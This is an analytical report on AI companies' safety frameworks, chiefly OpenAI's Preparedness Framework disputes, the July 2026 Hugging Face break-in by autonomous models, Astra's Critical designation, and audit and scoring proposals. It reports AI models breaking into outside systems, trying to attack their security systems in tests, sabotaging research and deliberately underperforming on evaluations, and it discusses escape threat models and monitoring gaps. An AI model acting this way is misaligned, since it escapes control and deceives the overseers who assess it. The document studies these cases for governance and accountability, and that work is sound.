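| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. |
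| Long-range autonomy, response column | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report. |
| Claims that could show protection against misalignment | The model lacks autonomy, has the right values or follows instructions reliably; or oversight catches harmful actions, or the system's design prevents them. |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

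In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored what users did with it, among other safeguards against misuse. It did not claim to have the misalignment safeguards that the framework lists for large-scale internal deployment.

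OpenAI explained in a system card note that it had recently realized its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this interpretation and was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reached the same conclusion.

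The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column lists one condition for the misalignment safeguards, large-scale internal deployment, and the drafters could have added a second there if they had wanted one. GPT-5.3-Codex probably met that condition, since OpenAI describes a large-scale system for monitoring its employees' use of Codex.

The rest of the table also supports this interpretation. The entries for High biological capability and High self-improvement do not include misalignment safeguards, so the drafters apparently saw something special about cybersecurity. The framework already required a misalignment report for an autonomous model that was High in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it added little beyond a required standard for safeguards.

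The text supports OpenAI's interpretation more than its critics acknowledge. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should correspond to a risk beside it. The only risk in the cybersecurity entry that a misaligned model would clearly cause on its own is the one that begins "in conjunction with". One can reasonably infer that a safeguard against this risk is unnecessary when the risk is absent.

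The requirement for a misalignment report is harder to interpret. It appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, so it may apply only to models with that ability. But read on its own, the sentence covers any High model, including GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's interpretation also fits the purpose of the safeguards. To escape OpenAI's control, a model would need the skill to defeat security measures and the autonomy to keep working without help. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to escape, however good it is at hacking. But because OpenAI is claiming that a requirement does not apply, it has to show that the hazard is absent.

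The list of possible safeguard claims treats lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement, and gives evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. A developer could therefore accept the Midas Project's interpretation and still comply by proving that its model was not autonomous. The main practical difference is that, on OpenAI's interpretation, the developer does not have to prove this, because the requirement applies only once somebody has evidence of autonomy.

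OpenAI wrote the framework, so its account of what it meant deserves some weight. But it gave that account on the day it released a model that appeared to lack a required safeguard. A draft or internal memo from April 2025 would be much better evidence, and OpenAI has not published one.

### Uncertainty about autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no established threshold for it. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks using the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in these evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

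The public evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular tested the model on a set of scenarios that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. This supports OpenAI's position, because a model that escaped would need similar skills.

Other results were less reassuring. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. It succeeded at least once in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI thought suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

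Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It warned that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm. Apollo had explicitly instructed the model to carry out short acts of sabotage, so its results did not show that the model would plan a long one by itself. But it also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on capability tests, so a proxy evaluation could miss an ability that a model was hiding.

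Even a fairly good proxy leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose OpenAI had initially thought that the model was as likely to have long-range autonomy as to lack it. Suppose also that the proxy detects autonomy in 70% of models that have it and wrongly detects it in 10% of those that don't. If the proxy finds nothing, the chance that the model is autonomous is still

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

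OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy. Mowshowitz objects that a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous level of autonomy should assume the model has reached it.

If nobody has an accepted test of autonomy, no developer can prove that a capable model lacks it. Under this strict rule, the requirement would therefore apply to nearly every High cyber model, and the words "in conjunction with" would have little effect. The rule could also penalize companies for honesty, because a company that published doubts about its tests would face more obligations than one that kept quiet.

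OpenAI should still bear the uncertainty. It would benefit from an early release, and it was in the best position to develop a better test because it had far more access to the model than outsiders did. In April 2025 it had committed to invest in rigorous evaluations of long-range autonomy, but ten months later it still lacked such a test.

OpenAI could have borne the uncertainty without shelving the model until a test existed. It could have relied on another claim from the framework's list, such as effective oversight. It already monitored employees' use of Codex, but it only reviewed activity afterwards, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It could have blocked risky actions as they happened or restricted the model's access inside the company. It could also have published a clearer version of the framework before releasing the model,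 so that people could at least object to the change.

### The July 2026 incident

According to Fortune (2026), the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a July 2026 test were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

The incident weakened OpenAI's argument about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from misalignment safeguards because it supposedly lacked long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were for models that clearly had it. The models in the incident reportedly operated on their own for days. This shows that the risk OpenAI had described in 2025 was real, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier.

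It is less clear that following the Midas Project's interpretation would have prevented the attack. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. The requirement may therefore have left out one of the most dangerous settings, because a cybersecurity test encourages a model to attack systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI found in retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the incident.

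Critics also asked whether the models already counted as Critical under the framework. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Johnston said that a plain reading suggested they did, but that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws the models exploited might not have included the most severe kinds. However, a model can also qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, which doesn't require flaws of every severity.

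OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI later described another model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the unreleased model that rating.

### Astra and the duty to halt development

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the July attack. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

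OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and continued work that did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt" rather than "slow".

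On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, the company designated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release.

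| What the framework contains | What OpenAI did | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls the day after concluding that Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| Add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or is forecast to | Isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitored Astra whenever it used tools | Yes, if the controls were adequate |
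| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work, held its largest run and continued other training under new controls | Disputable |
| "We expect" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Designated Astra Critical without publishing an update | No |
| Deploy the model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Judged the safeguards sufficient and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions | Yes, by OpenAI's own judgement |

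Whether OpenAI complied with the duty to halt depends partly on when that duty began. The framework applies it to models that reach the Critical threshold, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. If the duty began only when OpenAI designated Astra Critical, OpenAI never had to halt, because by then it already considered the safeguards adequate. But a company could then always avoid the duty by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. Under the same rule, the duty to halt Astra would have begun by 7 August.

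The word "specified" also helps OpenAI because, read literally, it requires the company only to decide what safeguards a Critical model needs, not to have them running. OpenAI could argue that it did this when it announced its new controls on 7 August, and could therefore continue any work that met them. Other passages largely rule out this reading by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But the framework gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI has not published a separate Critical standard for outsiders to compare with its controls.

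A complete halt might not have served the requirement's purpose. Stopping training does not make an existing model safe, because someone could still steal it. Engineers also need to run the model to test whether its safeguards work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which fits the aim of protecting people before a Critical model can do harm.

This argument does not justify training that makes the model more capable. OpenAI described its smaller runs as a way to study the model's behaviour and test safeguards, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much the runs also improved Astra's abilities. If the improvement was substantial, development continued in the sense that matters most. If the runs were mainly safety tests, OpenAI did not literally "halt", but it did not defeat the purpose of halting either.

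The missing update is a clearer departure from the framework. OpenAI did not strictly promise one, since the framework describes only what the company expected to do. But if OpenAI had published a standard before Astra reached Critical, everyone would have known what it had to achieve before it resumed training. Instead, the company set new requirements while an expensive model was on hold, and then judged that it had met them.

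### Astra's release and the unfinished revision

OpenAI's evidence for designating Astra Critical was strong. Experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The threshold requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have argued that two were too few, but it chose the more cautious interpretation.

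Some of OpenAI's evidence about safeguards was also encouraging. In a test based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, which could matter when hundreds of agents work at once. The result is also weak evidence of how Astra would respond to temptations unlike the one OpenAI had already seen.

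Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the 8.5% is an average over many different tricks. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse, and it monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. The release therefore depended on how well these layers worked together. OpenAI promised further test results in Astra's system card.

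OpenAI had improved its monitoring for misaligned actions, which it considered inadequate in February. On research systems, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a serious problem. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is a long time for a model that can attack computers automatically, so this monitoring could not replace strong isolation. In the public version, OpenAI added monitoring that could stop a suspicious task automatically. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this could also interrupt legitimate work.

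OpenAI has since released Astra but has taken longer to revise its Preparedness Framework. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the policy (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI described safety cases as a goal it was working towards and was still preparing a framework for them.

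By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also reports that the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Despite these substantial changes, OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, so its main public policy still described a Critical model as something the company did not yet have.

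### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives some of these promises legal force. Since January 2026 it has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

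The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. In Nolan's February article, Johnston described this as a low standard, since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex was potentially serious because, if the framework required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI could have broken the law by omitting them, even if nobody was harmed. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

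In May 2026 OpenAI identified its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) as the document it considered binding. It serves as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

This change affects the dispute over Astra because the new document's top cyber risk level has almost the same definition as Critical but does not require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI can continue developing a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Even if OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework in August, it may not have broken the document that SB 53 required it to follow.

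In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document with fewer firm commitments than its voluntary policy. A company may reasonably want to separate the two so that it can experiment with ambitious safety measures without risking a penalty whenever one proves impractical, but the strongest promises may then be the hardest to enforce.

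The penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion. Mowshowitz argues that a fine of a few million dollars would not justify delaying a model by even a day. He also notes that SB 53 can punish a company that makes good commitments and discloses that it missed them, while a company that promises less faces less risk.

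SB 53 did not cover the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since called for a stronger law.

### The state's lawsuit

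On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

These laws do not depend on what a company promised. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be unfair even if the company's own policy allows it. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI endangered the public, and it does not have to prove that the company misread "in conjunction with" or that a test counts as an internal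 deployment.

The Preparedness Framework could still be useful evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that an autonomous model might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, which would make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this. OpenAI could reply that recognising a risk does not prove carelessness, and that a company should not be worse off for writing it down. The state may find it harder to show that an attack on one company's systems affected enough people to be a public nuisance.

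OpenAI's February statement that it complied with SB 53 does not rebut these claims, because a company can follow its own framework and still act unfairly or create a nuisance. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served with a complaint, so in early December the case had barely begun.

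## Scoring AI companies' safety frameworks

The disputes over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were about a few passages. Researchers have also graded companies' whole policies, reducing each company's partial compliance to a percentage. Percentages make companies easy to compare, but they depend on what the researchers count, how they weight each item, and whether a high mark on one item can make up for a low mark on another.

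### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power, banking and other high-risk industries to AI.

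The 65 criteria are divided into four groups, each counting for a quarter of the total score. The first covers how a company identifies risks, and the second how it measures them and decides how much risk to accept. The third covers the measures that reduce risk, and the fourth governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement of what matters most.

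A policy can earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

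The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on every criterion would total 54%, so most companies could triple their scores by copying their competitors' commitments, though keeping those commitments would be harder than copying them.

The ranking depends on what the researchers chose to count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it looked beyond the written policies. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy. Even if the scoring was fair, a policy that SaferAI helped write was likely to match SaferAI's idea of a good one.

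### How Amazon scored 74% on containment

Containment measures are security controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out. The researchers gave 60% of the marks for defining these measures precisely at each security level the policy requires, and 40% for proof that the measures reach that level.

Amazon earned 90% for its definitions, which fill nearly three pages and name specific encryption standards. It earned 50% for proof because it uses formal methods, which are mathematical checks, to verify some of the measures. Its mark was therefore

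0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%,

the highest of the twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40%. xAI got nothing, because its policy claimed "appropriate information security standards" without describing them.

A company is also marked on how well its process lets outsiders verify its containment, and that mark replaces the average if it is higher. This makes sense because a company may have good reasons not to publish the details of its security. No company benefited, since the best mark for outside verification was 25%.

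Containment has little effect on the final score. The measures carry 35% of the marks for half of one group, and the group is a quarter of the total, so their overall weight is

0.35 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 4.4%.

Amazon's 74-point lead over xAI on this criterion is therefore worth only about 3 points overall. A company with no containment measures but full marks on everything else would score more than 95%.

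A one-point gap between total scores means little. If the markers had given Google DeepMind 50% instead of 25% for its containment definitions, its total would have risen by about 0.7 points, closing most of the gap with Meta.

### Whether criteria from other industries fit

Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. AI companies have no comparable record, so a low score might only mean that the test doesn't suit them. Under one criterion, companies must state their maximum acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and all twelve scored zero. A company could earn marks by promising to accept no more than a one in a million chance of a thousand deaths a year, even if nobody could tell whether it was keeping the promise. Precise figures can be badly wrong even in aviation, as Boeing's prediction for the 787's batteries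 was.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose a demanding standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI companies need more foresight than those industries did, because some AI accidents could be irreversible and leave no chance to learn from them.

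Their results suggest that some of the borrowed criteria fit AI companies much better than others. A company that matched the best mark on each governance criterion would score 75%, but the median was 20%. Boards, risk officers and internal auditors work in much the same way in any large company, so AI companies can have them too, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. For measuring risk and deciding how much to accept, even the best marks add up to only 39%, and the researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A zero for internal audit is therefore better evidence of neglect than a zero for a numerical risk limit. The overall percentage combines both kinds of criteria, so the separate group scores are more informative.

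### Promises, performance and effects

These scores measure what companies promise. They don't measure performance (whether a company keeps its promises) or effect (whether anyone is safer as a result). Suppose a company promises to hire outsiders to test its security by attacking it. It keeps that promise once the outsiders carry out the attacks. The promise has an effect only if the company fixes the weaknesses they find and the fixes would stop a real thief.

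A company may make a good commitment and then not fully keep it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. OpenAI tied for the highest mark on its policy for pausing development because it promised to halt work on a Critical model, but it only partly paused work on Astra.

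*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to score how well sixteen companies kept eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the mean was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

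The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail can help attackers. The study therefore measures the performance that companies report. Reading the reports also took judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest.

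Some scores were also raised by credit for requirements that did not apply. Four indicators concerned ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models produced neither received full marks on all four. Those marks were worth 13 percentage points, equal to Apple's entire score. Leaving out inapplicable indicators would be fairer. A company that met 11 of the 30 indicators, including these four, would then fall from 37% to 27%, because it met only 7 of the 26 that applied to it.

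Fulfilling a commitment can also have little effect. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Every company received a point for describing what its models could do, but companies have commercial reasons to do this anyway. To estimate the effect of a commitment, an assessor needs to know what the company would have done without it. The researchers therefore recommend that soon after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to fulfil it and what they changed.

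### Averages, minimums and mandatory cores

A total can also hide a serious gap. Consider three developers that an assessor has scored on four requirements, with every score based on tests of what the developer actually does:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 75% | 100% | 100% |
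| Containment | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| **Average with equal weights** | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Average with 40% of the weight on containment** | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| **Minimum rule (lowest score)** | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mandatory core (at least 70% on containment, then the average)** | 75% | Fail | 75% |

With equal weights, all three developers get the same score, even though anyone who gets into Developer B's network can steal its model. Giving containment twice the weight of any other requirement lowers B's score to 60%, but B would still rank above a developer that scored 59% on every requirement.

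Taking the lowest score exposes B, but it treats C just as harshly, even though C's missing report does not let anyone steal a model. The rule also becomes useless when there are many criteria. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so all twelve would score zero overall.

A mandatory core separates B from C. The assessor first checks a few requirements that every developer must meet, then averages scores only for those that pass. Choosing the core and the pass mark is difficult. If the pass mark for containment is 70%, a developer with 69% fails and one with 71% passes, though their security may be practically identical.

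Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another when the measures in both areas guard against the same harm. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitoring program catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. The same share gets through if the model refuses 98% and the program catches only half of the rest. This assumes that the requests the model fails to refuse are no harder than others for the program to catch, which an assessor would have to test.

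Neither measure helps once someone has stolen the model. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% through the public product and 5% through a stolen copy. Perfect safeguards on the product would remove only the 1%. Containment therefore belongs in the core for any model that would be dangerous if stolen. It matters much less for models weaker than one anyone can download, and the EU Code exempts these weaker models.

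A company that fails the core should also face consequences. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that a company could delay certain development or deployment decisions until it complies in key areas. Under this rule, excellent reports would not be enough for Developer B to release its next model.

### Companies, auditors and public bodies as judges

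The developer knows its own systems best, but it gains from a favourable judgement, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment. An outside reviewer has less to gain and may notice what employees have stopped seeing. Some staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, though others will keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

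Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. A company that promises very little can easily pass a compliance review, so an assessor who reads that a company complied fully should also check what it promised.

Few organizations have all the skills needed for a compliance review. The big accounting firms have long experience checking compliance and protecting clients' secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. The paper's more ambitious proposals combine an accounting firm with AI specialists.

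An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Separating designers from assessors, as the payment card rules do, does not remove this conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, it calls for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

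The paper proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first level matches best current practice. The second requires more access to private information and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

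A public body does not depend on a developer for its next contract, and the law can give it power to demand documents. But it needs enough experts to understand those documents, and the EU's AI Office may lack them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having private auditors examine the companies while a government-backed body supervises the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee such auditors. A small public staff could oversee auditors more easily than it could examine every model, but it would still need the skill to recognize a bad audit.

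### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. California's SB 53 does not require them. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers that make the most computationally demanding models and have revenue above $500 million a year. An independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

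According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill bars auditors from having any financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which can't depend on the audit's result. These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and so must decide how to weigh successes against failures. An auditor who gives every requirement equal weight could say that Developer B substantially complied because it met three of four requirements, while one who considers containment essential would say that it did not. According to Levi and colleagues, the law requires the auditor to explain each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. A careful auditor would list the deviations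 either way, because readers can't judge whether compliance was substantial without knowing what was missing.

TechNet, an industry coalition, objected to this kind of discretion, complaining that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that both specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses whether auditors are capable, but capable auditors may still disagree with each other. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on a quarter of their scores, even though they were answering yes-or-no questions about the same public documents. Guidance from the state on which failures rule out substantial compliance would help.

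The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that the developer makes the redactions and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, but may have to rely on the redacted copy when deciding whether to sue.

### Cost, secrecy and audits that go out of date

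Audits take managers' and engineers' time as well as money, and part of this burden is the same whatever the company's size. This is a good reason to spare small developers, as the revenue threshold in Illinois does. The burden is a weaker objection from a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can also save the auditor time by reviewing itself first and appointing one person to find documents and arrange interviews.

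A more serious problem is that a reviewer who learns how a developer protects its models could leak that knowledge or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file a reviewer opens, limiting each reviewer to the information they need, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions reduce the risk but slow the review. If a developer withholds everything sensitive, the report will cover only the least important material.

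Developers can give reviewers more access by bringing them into their offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees doing similar work. The evaluators can then use sensitive systems without taking copies away, and can ask the engineer responsible about an unexpected finding.

Two small trials have produced useful results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and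 they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would control the rest of the report and tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Illinois could adopt the same rule for its audits, so the public would at least know when a redaction hid something important.

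Even an excellent audit can soon be out of date. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in less than seven months. An auditor who visited once a year could have approved safeguards for the first model and not returned until after the second was released. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an approval of OpenAI's monitoring might lapse once the company began running hundreds of agents together. They also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews.

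Embedded evaluators could notice such changes as they happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. But evaluators who work in a company's office for years may adopt its staff's assumptions or hope to get a job there. Regularly replacing some evaluators would help, though the new ones would need time to learn the systems they were judging.

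## How to decide whether the intent has been met

Even an evaluator who works in the developer's office needs a method for turning findings into a verdict. The eight cases can help develop one because they differ in what the developer claimed, what evidence it had and who decided.

| Case | Kind of claim | Intent of the requirement | Evidence offered | Who judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
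| Payment card security | Equivalence | A stolen password alone should not let anyone in | A worksheet and tests of the substitute | An assessor, usually hired by the firm | Firms can pass with substitutes; no data on whether they suffer more breaches |
| Boeing 787 battery | Compliance with special conditions | No uncontrolled overheating | One nail test, abuse tests, the record of industrial cells | The FAA, partly through Boeing employees | Approved; two failures in 52,000 flight hours, then a steel enclosure |
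| AI medical devices | Similarity to a predicate | A new device should be as safe and effective as an existing one | Comparative data, often with no public clinical study | The FDA | Most cleared; 60 of 950 later recalled |
| Neural networks in cars and aircraft | Compliance as written, or neuron coverage as an equivalent | Testers should find untested and unwanted behaviour | Coverage figures | Certifiers, who may accept other methods | Full coverage can miss a fatal fault; the new aviation standard is still a draft |
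| Zoox robotaxi | Compliance by purpose, later an exemption | The driver should be able to see and to stop the vehicle | The company's own tests and analysis, partly confidential | Zoox, then NHTSA | Apparent noncompliance with eight standards; exempt until July 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Equivalence, or similarity to a safe model | Providers should assess and reduce systemic risks | A justification in the Model Report | The provider, then the AI Office | No announced finding on any substitute |
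| OpenAI's cyber safeguards | A requirement does not apply | A model should not escape its developer's control | Proxy evaluations of autonomy and expert opinion | OpenAI | Released without the safeguards; California later sued over another incident |
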